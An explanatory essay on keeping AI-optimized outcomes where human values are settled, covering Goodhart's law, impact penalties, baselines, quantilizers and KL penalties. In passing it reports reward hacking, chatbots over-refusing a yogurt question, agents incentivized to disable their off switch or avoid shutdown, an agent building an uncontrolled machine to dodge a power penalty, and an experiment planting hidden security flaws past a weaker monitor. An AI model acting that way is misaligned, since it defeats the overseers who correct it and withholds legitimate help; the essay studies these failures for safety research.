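# Keeping AI-optimized outcomes within the range where human values are settled

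## What does it mean for human values to be settled in some situations and not in others?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people want. Much of its theory is about optimizers, which are systems that search through possible actions for the one whose outcome scores highest by some measure. A weak optimizer chooses among outcomes much like those people already live with. A very powerful one could bring about outcomes that nobody has ever lived in, where people's judgments of better and worse start to conflict, or people can't judge at all. For example, almost everyone agrees that a town is better off with clean water, but thoughtful people disagree about whether a world of ten billion people is better than a trillion software copies of one contented person, and many find that they have no view. In this field, "conservatism" has no political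 meaning and refers to rules that would keep an optimizer close to outcomes people can judge.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

People can seldom write down what they care about, so they measure something simpler, a proxy. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists everyday examples, such as test scores for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare. In much of current AI training, the proxy is a reward model, a program trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will like. Its scores are then used to train a chatbot. Proxies tend to fail when they are optimized too hard. Neth gives the example of a university department that counts publications. Research improves at first, but then the staff, short of time, publish many variations on one paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law,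 named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) attributes the familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, to Strathern, who later generalized Goodhart's observation.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law, of which the extremal one matters most for strong optimizers. A proxy tracks a goal in ordinary conditions, but an optimizer pushes the proxy to an extreme value that may occur only in conditions very different from those people observed, where the relation no longer holds. Sometimes this happens because people fitted too simple a model. A low-degree polynomial fits well while the higher-order terms are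 small, but the optimizer moves to the region where they are large. In other cases the relation itself changes past a boundary. Wind speed depends on height in one way within the atmospheric boundary layer, the air nearest the ground, and in another way above it, so even a perfect model of the layer gives wrong predictions above it.

Chatbot training already has this problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward hacking as a shift of this kind, in which people give feedback on one range of answers, training produces another, and the reward model has to extrapolate to lengths, formats and loopholes that were rare in the feedback. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can tell beforehand how much optimization is too much, and conclude that general-purpose systems need a limit on how hard they optimize.

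### Alexander's transit map

In all of this, the goal stays fixed and only the measure goes wrong. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Scott Alexander, 2018) asks whether the goal is still well defined at the extremes, using happiness as an example. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people report how meaningful their lives are. Yet nobody doubts that a rich man with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Children learn the word "happiness" from clear cases like this, which don't determine whether it means satisfaction with life or positive emotion. Two people could therefore learn different concepts and never notice, because they would agree that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea and disagree only on questions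 like whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica.

Alexander thinks the same is true of moral systems. Utilitarianism, religious morality and rule-based ethics all have to fit the same ordinary cases, so under all of them charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism leads to a universe filled with rats on heroin, and religious morality leads to everyone singing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares this to the San Francisco Bay Area's train map. Several lines share the route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, and a passenger making that trip can board any of them. Beyond West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. The same divergence occurs within individual people, whose intuitions amount to a wish to follow every line at once.

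He adds that this is a problem only for people who, like him, think morality has to do with human conceptions of it. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of those conceptions can reply that one of the lines goes to the right place, and that the strange cases are merely hard. A reader objected that if Alexander had no real moral system underneath, the extreme cases should leave him indifferent, but they disgust him. A second commenter, gjm, answered that disgust is raw material for moral judgment, and that a person may react strongly to a case and still not know what to conclude after careful thought. That reply seems right, though the objector also has a point, since disgust at both extremes may well show that each is worse than the present while leaving open which is worse.

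The essay's premise, that the same examples can leave different learners with different standards, has some support from machine learning. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference data, with the same frozen base model and only the scoring layers free to vary. The variance of the ten scores for a single answer ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4 on each of four test sets, and constant offsets between the models did not account for it. This shows that data can leave a learner's standard open, but not whether any of the ten models was correct.

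### Goodhart's law without true values

The usual statement of the danger assumes that there is a correct standard and that the AI's standard departs from it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent formal version. A human value function assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each state of a finite world, and training guarantees only that the AI's function differs from it on at most some fraction of states. The AI's function is called catastrophic if increasing optimization power must drive expected human value down to its minimum. Provided that humans count no state as perfect and do not value all states equally, a catastrophic function can satisfy the guarantee as soon as it permits disagreement on a single state. In the paper's example, a railway junction has two switches, and humans score its four settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0,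 where 0 is a crash. An AI that matches the first three scores but gives the crash a 1 will crash the trains. The theorem does not estimate how likely training is to produce such a function.

Charlie Steiner calls this the "Absolute Goodhart" picture in *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in a series on Goodhart's law, and rejects its starting point. Humans are physical systems, and to infer a person's preferences, an observer has to choose how to model the person and their surroundings. More than one choice fits the facts. In Steiner's view, the resulting models can all be acceptable models of the same person, and no further fact makes one of them the true one, so they are not competing guesses at a hidden truth to which one might assign probabilities.

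Goodhart's law then takes a relative form, in which strong optimization for one inferred model of human values pushes the world into states where that model conflicts with other reasonable models. Steiner also says that none of these states is an indescribable heaven, a claim that needs its own defence. Under the relative form, an AI can also fail by resolving a conflict between models in a way people would reject, or by pushing the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to describe humans as having preferences.

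The two pictures look alike on easy problems. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that, after training weighted heavily towards harmlessness, chatbots refuse to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewards these refusals, while another reward model, not used in training, penalizes them. As in Steiner's account, optimization has made two models of human preference diverge, but here any reader can tell which one is wrong. His account is useful only in cases where no reader can tell.

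One could fairly object that Steiner has shown only that human values are hard to infer, and that there could still be one right answer. The argument from competing models also needs the premise that no more evidence or reflection would show which model is right. That premise is much more plausible for copied minds than for yogurt.

Much of Goodhart's law still holds even if Steiner is right. Neth studies a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which resources are limited and the proxy tracks only some of the features that people value. Fully optimizing the proxy drives every untracked feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources left there could have raised the score. Suppose friendship is untracked, and every feasible state with friendship at its minimum is worse than the present. Then the optimizer makes things worse. This conclusion requires only an ordering of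 states from worse to better, and the ordering can leave some pairs of states unranked. If all reasonable models of human values rank the minimum-friendship states below the present, the result is worse under all of them.

### Settled comparisons and the settled range

An *admissible value function* is a way of scoring outcomes that fits everything that fixes human values at least as well as any rival does. People dispute what fixes human values, but most lists would include considered judgments, choices, and people's views on how to handle conflicts among these. A function that fits the data so far but that further evidence would refute is not admissible, and someone who cannot yet rule it out is merely ignorant. *Indeterminacy* is the absence of any fact about which of two outcomes is better. A comparison of two outcomes is *settled* if every admissible value function ranks them the same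 way.

Philosophers use the same construction for vague words. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, John Broome gives the example of being redder than a given colour. Some colours definitely have this property, some definitely lack it, and others are borderline. On the theory he assumes, a vague property is a set of sharp properties, called its "sharpenings", and a borderline case has some of these and lacks others. Each admissible value function is, in effect, a sharpening of "better than".

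Philosophers disagree about whether hard choices between values are vague in this way. On one reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, two items are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Elson (2017), in *Incommensurability as vagueness*, argues that in such cases it may be indeterminate which is better, whereas Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out incommensurability. The dispute makes little difference to an optimizer, because on either view neither option is determinately better.

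A *settled range* is a set of outcomes, containing the present one, among which all comparisons are settled. A toy case shows how it behaves. Let outcomes be numbers x from 0, the present, to 3; think of x as how far technology has remade human life. Two value functions are admissible:

- A(x) = x.
- B(x) = x for x up to 1, and B(x) = 2 − x beyond 1.

| Outcome x | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
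| Score under A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Score under B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1 |

The functions are identical up to 1, so no choices observed in that range could distinguish them. Past 1, A rises and B falls. An optimizer that maximizes B stops at 1, while one that maximizes A goes to 3, which has a lower value under B than the present does.

The settled range runs from 0 to 1. The outcome 1.9 lies outside it because function A ranks 1.9 above 1 and function B ranks it below 1. But A gives 1.9 a value of 1.9 and B gives it 0.1, so both rank it above 0, and moving there from the present, at 0, is a settled improvement.

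Suppose outcome y is larger than outcome x. A always prefers y. B also prefers y if neither outcome exceeds 1, but prefers x if both do. If only y exceeds 1, B prefers y exactly when 2 − y is greater than x. The comparison is therefore settled exactly when x + y is less than 2. Every outcome between 0 and 2 is a settled improvement on the present, which is at 0. But A and B agree on how to rank all the outcomes from 0 up to a given limit only if that limit is no more than 1.

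Two complications also apply to real cases. First, the definition allows odd sets, such as one containing only 0 and 1.9, so the range that matters is the longest unbroken stretch starting from the present. Second, describing a situation with a single number hides trade-offs. People who weigh leisure and income differently disagree about small exchanges of one for the other even in ordinary circumstances, so if both weightings are admissible, those exchanges are unsettled even there. Any settled range in the actual world must therefore be more irregular than an interval on a line.

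### Familiar is not the same as settled

A *familiar state* is one that resembles states people have lived in and judged. Human values tend to be settled in familiar states and unsettled in unfamiliar ones, but they are sometimes unsettled in familiar states and settled in unfamiliar ones.

| | Settled | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Ordinary theft | Abortion; the treatment of animals |
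| **New** | A cure for a painful disease | Copied minds |

Abortion and the treatment of animals are familiar moral questions, but long experience with them has not brought agreement. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) cites an argument by Arvan that moral disagreement persists among both the public and moral theorists. Such disagreement makes it hard to call these questions settled, though it does not prove that they lack a determinate answer, because one side may be mistaken.

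Conversely, people can have firm views about things they have never encountered. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a stranger to him, would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He has never seen the cousin deal with scorpions, but he infers the preference from other things the cousin presumably cares about, such as his health. Values are connected in this way because people want many things as a means to other things they want, so an AI could predict human attitudes even to unprecedented catastrophes. By the same reasoning, the value of a new cure for a painful disease is settled because the cure serves ends on which the admissible functions already agree.

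De Font-Reaulx goes further and says that this structure makes human values predictable over arbitrary outcomes. His examples support only the weaker claim that we can predict values where people's more basic values clearly imply an answer. With copied minds, they may not. For example, people want others to stay alive, but that doesn't determine whether deleting one of a thousand identical copies of a person counts as a death.

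Most conservative methods measure how familiar a state is, although the argument for them depends on whether human values are settled there. They measure familiarity because engineers can compute how far a state lies from some reference point, whereas nobody has a list of the admissible value functions, and the usual training data do little to supply one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people giving preference data must generally pick one of two options and cannot answer that the two are incomparable. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects that when a choice is hard, there may be no preference for the data to reveal. Pooling adds another problem, because according to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on many people's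 choices cannot distinguish cases where they all agree from cases where they split evenly.

Familiarity has some use as a substitute for settled values, since the same work notes that reward models are especially uncertain about inputs far from their training data. But a rule based on familiarity would allow an AI to take sides on abortion, even though values on that familiar topic are unsettled, and would wrongly treat the cure as dangerous because it is unfamiliar. One reader of Steiner's post observed that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially when people want AI systems to invent new technology.

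### The conservative proposal

A comment under Alexander's essay proposes that anyone who offers a good answer to morality should also describe the worlds in which it works and provide a way to stay inside them. For AI, this means that a system powerful enough to choose among very unfamiliar outcomes should keep the world within the range where human values are settled, or as close to it as the available measures allow.

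There are three main methods for keeping AI-optimized outcomes within the range where human values are settled. An *impact penalty* reduces a system's reward in proportion to how far the system moves the world from a *baseline*, the state against which its designers measure its effects. A *conservative concept boundary* is a simple rule for a concept that covers the known examples and as little else as possible, so that a system told to make medicine produces only things that closely resemble known medicines. *Abstention* means the system declines to act, or falls back on a default action, when its models of human values fail a stated test of agreement.

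Steiner thinks proposals for avoiding large effects help an AI to be careful about leaving familiar territory, but do little about bad outcomes within it and severely limit anyone who wants to renovate the galaxy. On the number line, an impact penalty penalizes every step away from 0, including the steps below 1 that are improvements according to both A and B. Abstention is based directly on disagreement between the functions, but what it permits depends on the test. If both functions must rank an outcome above the present, the system may go anywhere short of 2. If they must rank all the available options in the same order, it has to stop at 1.

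## How can an AI be penalized for moving the world away from familiar states?

Impact penalties come from reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Designers can usually describe the task they want done, but they can't list everything the agent should leave alone. If they reward a robot for carrying a box across a room quickly, and a vase stands in the way, the robot does best by walking straight through the vase. An impact penalty tries to cover all such omissions with a single term. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

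r − w × d(s, b).

Here r is the task reward, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, b is the baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from b, and w is a weight the designers choose.

The agent can still do damage that the task requires, because the penalty reduces its reward but doesn't forbid any action. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase with an omelette, which can't be made without breaking eggs. Suppose that breaking the vase or the eggs counts as a deviation of 0.5, that the time lost walking round the vase reduces the robot's reward by 0.1, and that making an omelette adds 10. The robot goes round the vase if the weight on the penalty is above 0.2, and it still makes the omelette if the weight is below 20.

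### Low-impact AI

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) wanted a penalty that would work even for an extremely powerful AI. Their AI has a simple goal u, such as making paperclips, and maximizes u − μR, where μ is the penalty's weight and R is the AI's impact compared with a world in which it was never switched on. To make that world a real possibility, they send the start signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. The AI can then compare its predictions for the signal arriving and for it failing.

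One definition of the penalty R describes the world by millions or billions of assorted quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination of values has one probability if the AI is on and another if it is off, and R is the largest difference between the two across all combinations. The hope is that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of these quantities. Because R compares probabilities, it barely penalizes effects that nobody could have predicted. For example, if the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then swings a close election, the effect is large but the probabilities barely change.

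How well the penalty works depends on which quantities are on the list. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review an argument against choosing them by physical size. An AI's actions might slightly unbalance the Earth, which over a billion years would shift the planets' orbits by an amount the AI can estimate. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. Designers therefore have to pick quantities that people care about, which brings back part of the problem of describing human values.

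Requiring low impact also rules out some good actions. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, a low-impact AI will not aim the laser that would deflect it, because the result would differ too much from the baseline world, in which the asteroid hits. Armstrong and Levinstein's solution uses two AIs, each of which computes one of the laser's two coordinates assuming the other AI is off. The laser would miss with only one of the coordinates, so each AI can count its own output as low-impact, but the two outputs together aim the laser correctly. The method fails if either AI can observe that the other is running.

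### Choosing the baseline

The starting state is the obvious baseline and the closest to the idea of staying with what people know, but the world also changes without the agent. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a dish on a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt moves towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. Once the customer has eaten, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent penalized for departures from that state has a reason to take the dish off the belt first, which they call interference.

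Comparing the actual world with one in which the agent never acted removes the problem, since the customer eats in that world too. But this comparison goes wrong when the task is to prevent something. Suppose a vase on the belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off. The vase breaks in the comparison world, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. Its best plan is therefore to take the vase off, collect the reward, and put the vase back, which is called offsetting.

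Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a stepwise baseline, the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at this one step. The agent then pays once for lifting the vase and has no reason to return it. The stepwise baseline has difficulties of its own:

- Effects can arrive late. If the agent places a vase on the belt, the vase breaks several steps later, and by then the broken vase belongs to the baseline. To catch this, the designers have to simulate both worlds forward with the agent idle and compare the results.
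- Doing nothing can be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where at any moment idleness leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then costs nothing extra.
- Some offsetting is good. In an example that Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless it shuts the door again. Under the stepwise baseline it pays for the vase when it opens the door, and shutting the door earns nothing back.

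A baseline that moves with every step may also let small changes accumulate, which a later section discusses. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward the agent for staying able to perform possible future tasks. Lindner and colleagues interpret this approach as permitting all offsetting and protecting the result of the task by rewarding the agent for as long as that result lasts. They object that such an agent has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it keeps receiving reward after the task is done. They conclude that the field still lacks a baseline that prevents only harmful offsetting.

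### Measuring the deviation

For example, suppose an agent can break either of two vases but cannot mend them. There are four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The baseline is the state with both intact.

**Unreachability** is 1 − R(s; b), where R(s; b) measures how easily the agent can get from the current state s back to the baseline b. R(x; y) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps from x to y by the best route and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. When γ is 1 and nothing happens by chance, R is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. If the agent breaks one of two vases, it can no longer reach the baseline, so the penalty is 1. The penalty stays at 1 if it breaks the second vase too, so it gives the agent no reason to spare that one.

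Krakovna and colleagues introduced **relative reachability** to fix this. The penalty is the average over all states x of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0), so it measures how much harder states have become to reach overall. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four states. With the first broken, it can reach two, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. With both broken, it can reach only its current state, so the penalty is 3/4, or 0.75.

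**Attainable utility** measures changes in how well the agent could pursue various goals, rather than in which states it could reach. Designers choose a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be unrelated to the task. The penalty is the average of |V(b) − V(s)| over that set, where V is the most reward the agent could collect under a given function from a state onwards. Suppose one function gives 1 point per step while the first vase is intact, and the other does the same for the second vase. With a discount of 0.9, 1 point per step forever adds up to 10. Breaking the first vase cuts the first function's value from 10 to 0 and leaves the second's unchanged, so the penalty is 5.

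| | One vase broken | Both broken |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Attainable utility | 5 | 10 |

Turner and colleagues divide the attainable-utility penalty by the total value available if the agent does nothing, which turns penalties of 5 and 10 into 0.5 and 1. They also penalize gains in ability, not just losses. If an agent expects its operators to switch it off at the next step, disabling the switch greatly increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains also hinders the agent from creating desirable change.

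### Choosing the weight

The number line from the previous section shows why the weight is hard to set. Outcomes run from 0, the present, to 3, and the settled range ends at 1. Suppose an AI maximizes the value function A, which scores outcome x as x, minus a penalty of w times x, for a total of (1 − w)x. The AI goes to 3 for every weight below 1 and stays at 0 for every weight above 1, so no weight makes it stop at 1. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance instead, the total is x − wx², which is highest at x = 1/(2w), so a weight of 0.5 makes the AI stop at 1. But the designers could choose 0.5 only if they already knew where the settled range ended.

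Armstrong and Levinstein worried about this kind of jump. One could start with a penalty weight so large that the AI does nothing and then lower it gradually, but a million reductions might change nothing and the next might lead to dangerous behaviour. There may also be no safe weight, because the mere fact that the AI had acted could affect economic policy and the development of later AI. Lindner and colleagues add that the pull towards inaction gets stronger as an agent gets better at predicting the detailed consequences of its actions.

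They also describe a problem that no penalty weight can fix. An AI runs a chemical plant, is rewarded for output, and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction produces a large amount of harmless waste and another produces a smaller amount of mostly toxic waste, the penalty favours the toxic one. A very high weight would make the AI shut the plant down, while the risk of toxic waste remains at any lower weight.

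### Tests in gridworlds

Most of the evidence comes from gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues tested each baseline with each deviation measure on the sushi and vase problems and on a third problem, in which a box blocks the agent's way. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck, and a slightly longer route pushes it somewhere it can be moved back from. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. For each penalty, the researchers tried weights from 0.1 to 300, kept the best, and averaged the scores over 20 runs. They scaled the scores so that 0 meant the unwanted behaviour and 1 the best possible.

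| Problem | Starting-state baseline | Never-acted baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Relative reachability and attainable utility fail | All pass | All pass |
| Vase | All pass | Most versions fail | All pass |
| Box | Unreachability fails | Unreachability fails | Unreachability fails |

Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi problem and 0.98 on the vase problem, while those with the worst penalties scored 0 on both. On these problems, a badly designed penalty was worse than none. On the box problem, agents with no penalty scored 0, and agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1. Both measures passed all three problems with the stepwise baseline.

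Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five gridworlds. They used 30 random auxiliary reward functions, which carried no information about what the designers wanted. An agent that planned nine steps ahead, used the stepwise baseline and counted both gains and losses passed all five tests. Each version that changed the baseline or counted only losses failed at least one. In the box problem, five random functions were enough. With a penalty weight w above 1, however, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero and made the scaled penalty exactly 1. The reward for finishing was therefore 1 − w, which is negative.

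These experiments isolate the incentives each design creates, but they provide little evidence about larger systems. Krakovna and colleagues computed reachability between every pair of states and used a perfect simulator to find their baselines, and neither is feasible in a complex environment.

### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, judged that these measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds, and built a game for testing them. The game is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. SafeLife has billions of possible states, and an agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking near it.

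In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents to create or remove cells of certain colours while the reward ignored the green patterns in their way. They scored side effects by how far the green cells at the end differed from what they would have been without an agent. The penalty used a single auxiliary reward function, which they made by letting an agent act at random for 100,000 steps and training a neural network to compress each observation into one number.

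They also trained a "Naive" agent with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. Of their tests, this one comes closest to penalizing unfamiliarity itself.

| Task | Side effects with attainable utility, relative to no penalty | Reward with attainable utility | Naive agent compared with attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 28% | Higher than with no penalty | Similarly few side effects, less reward |
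| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% of that with no penalty | Usually earns no reward |

The Naive agent's good scores on side effects partly reflect the design of the tasks. In the first three tasks, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, so comparing the world to its starting state is nearly the same as comparing it to a world without the agent. When other cells appeared by themselves, the agent wandered erratically. It was also penalized for moving a crate that it could easily have put back, while the attainable-utility agent received only a small penalty for that.

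The same paper reports that raising the weight's final value from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving. The main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on, and in a separate experiment side effects tended to increase with the number of different levels. The results therefore show that the method can work in a complicated world, but not that it would work in an unfamiliar one.

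### A test on language models

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the idea to large language models. It replaces the auxiliary reward functions with scores from weaker models that act as overseers, and it updates the weight automatically. After each action the weight changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η is a step size. With η at 0.3 and α at 0.05, one harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one.

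The main experiment used 300 real software problems. For each problem, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three fixes with different amounts of effort, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. The least thorough fix was the baseline. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every fix using ten calls, and each fix's penalty was the sum of the differences between its scores and the baseline's.

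| Rule for choosing a fix | Fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Penalty, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The penalty held the rate of harm at or below these targets, but at the 5% target it gave up most of the benefit of the thorough fixes. The tradeoff was better in a text adventure game, where a 15% target reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% and hardly changed the score. Overman and Bayati say their method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to rare catastrophes.

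Unsettled values create a further limit. The weight adjusts only if someone can judge after each action whether it did harm. That is possible for a planted security flaw, which nobody disputes is harmful, but when the admissible value functions disagree about an outcome, there is no agreed ℓ to feed back.

### Do these penalties keep the world familiar?

Turner and colleagues designed attainable utility preservation so that people could correct a mistaken reward later. The agent should keep options open because correction is useless once a robot has destroyed the factory's equipment. This aim is sensible, but a world can have many open options and still be one that people don't know how to judge.

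The first vase could also represent a disease, which is "intact" while it circulates and "broken" once an AI has permanently eradicated it. The relative reachability penalty is still 0.5, because the AI can no longer reach any state in which the disease exists. Yet every admissible value function ranks the world without the disease higher. A large enough reward for the cure would outweigh the penalty, as it did for the omelette, but then the reward would have to distinguish improvement from damage, because the penalty does not.

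Suppose an AI makes a million software copies of living people and keeps the ability to delete them and free the computers. It can still reach every state it could reach before, so the relative reachability penalty without discounting is zero. But returning to the original state requires deleting the copies, and human values are unsettled on whether that amounts to a million deaths. If the description of a state includes memories of the deleted copies, the AI can't fully restore the original state, but then the designers have already decided that those memories matter.

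Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning those weights from human feedback. This would help in the disease case. But Lindner and colleagues observe that it is easy to misspecify a value function meant to separate good effects from bad ones across all states. In the case of copied minds, people's feedback would also conflict.

The usual baselines also don't measure how familiar a state is. Researchers moved away from using the starting state as the baseline because it made agents interfere with sushi dinners. With the baselines that replaced it, an AI is penalized for changing the course of events. In the asteroid case, events would otherwise lead to a devastated planet, which is a very unfamiliar state, so the AI is penalized for preserving the world people know.

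A measure tied to the agent's own abilities also has a loophole, which Naiff and Goel describe. An agent penalized for becoming more powerful can build a second machine that it doesn't control and let that machine gain the power. This works only if building the machine doesn't itself incur a large penalty.

Lindner and colleagues propose that the agent ask its designers for feedback when the penalty is high. This would work well for the disease, since the penalty is high and people would quickly approve. Asking matters more in the case of the copied minds, but relative reachability without discounting gives them a penalty of zero, so the agent would never ask.

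## Does keeping an AI's behaviour familiar keep its outcomes familiar?

Impact penalties compare states of the world, but designers can compare behaviour instead. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a *reference policy* is a trusted one, such as the way experienced people do a job. If a system has to act much as those people do, its designers need only a record of what they did, rather than a baseline and a list of the features of the world that matter. The designers hope that actions that turned out acceptably in the past will continue to do so.

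### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design of this kind called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A q-quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by a score, keeps the best fraction q of them, and picks one at random. When q is 1, it imitates the reference policy. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer limited to actions the reference policy might take.

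Let D(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q under the reference policy, so it scales each of them up by at most 1/q to make the total 1. It never takes the others. Therefore Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

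Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most the reference policy's expected harm divided by q.

For example, suppose a human trader is equally likely to make any of 10,000 trades, and one of them would cause a market crash that costs other people $1 billion. The trader's expected harm is $100,000. If the crash trade is also the most profitable, a maximizer always makes it. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the 1,000 most profitable trades, so its expected harm is $1 million, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is $10 million.

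The derivation requires only that c is never negative, so the bound holds for every measure of harm at once. This is useful when values are unsettled, because nobody has to decide which admissible value function is right. But the reference policy must be fairly harmless under all of them.

The bound covers harms but ignores lost benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows why this can matter. Suppose the score leaves out great harm done by some of the reference policy's actions and great good done by others, and the two cancel on average. The best-scoring tenth of actions might include only the harmful ones. Carey proved that quantilizers offer the best guarantee when the good that the score can miss is limited, and no guarantee when the score can miss unlimited good and unlimited harm.

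He also tested quantilizers on three video-game tasks with misleading scores. The agents that maximized the score all exploited it, and quantilizers did better than they did. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation on two of the tasks. On the third, only the strictest quantilizer, with q at 0.01, did much better than imitation.

MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system quantilizes each of n decisions separately, the bound on its harm grows to 1/qⁿ times the reference policy's harm. With q at 0.5, the bound after 20 decisions is more than a million times the reference policy's harm. Every character in a computer virus is one that programmers type every day, so a system that picks characters one at a time could write a virus without typing an unusual character. Quantilizing over whole programs brings the bound back to 1/q times the reference policy's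 harm, but leaves much less room to improve on what programmers would have written.

### The penalty used to train language models

Developers of language models often use a softer restriction. In the standard form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, training maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference policy, and β is a weight. The reference policy is usually the same model before this stage of training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence:

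KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

To calculate the KL divergence, one works out how many times likelier training has made each answer the model now writes, then averages the logarithms. If every such answer has become ten times likelier, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A 0.1-quantilizer has the same divergence, but it limits the increase for every action, whereas the KL penalty limits only an average. Suppose training raises the probability of one harmful answer from one in a million to one in a thousand and scales down all the others by the same factor. The expected harm from that answer is now a thousand times greater, but the divergence is only about 0.006 nats.

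The penalty also doesn't protect against the reward model's mistakes when answers are equally familiar. *GARDO* (2025) uses a known formula for the best policy under this objective, in which an answer's probability is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r/β). If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and score 5 and 3, then with β at 0.5 the first becomes e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the second, even if the second is better.

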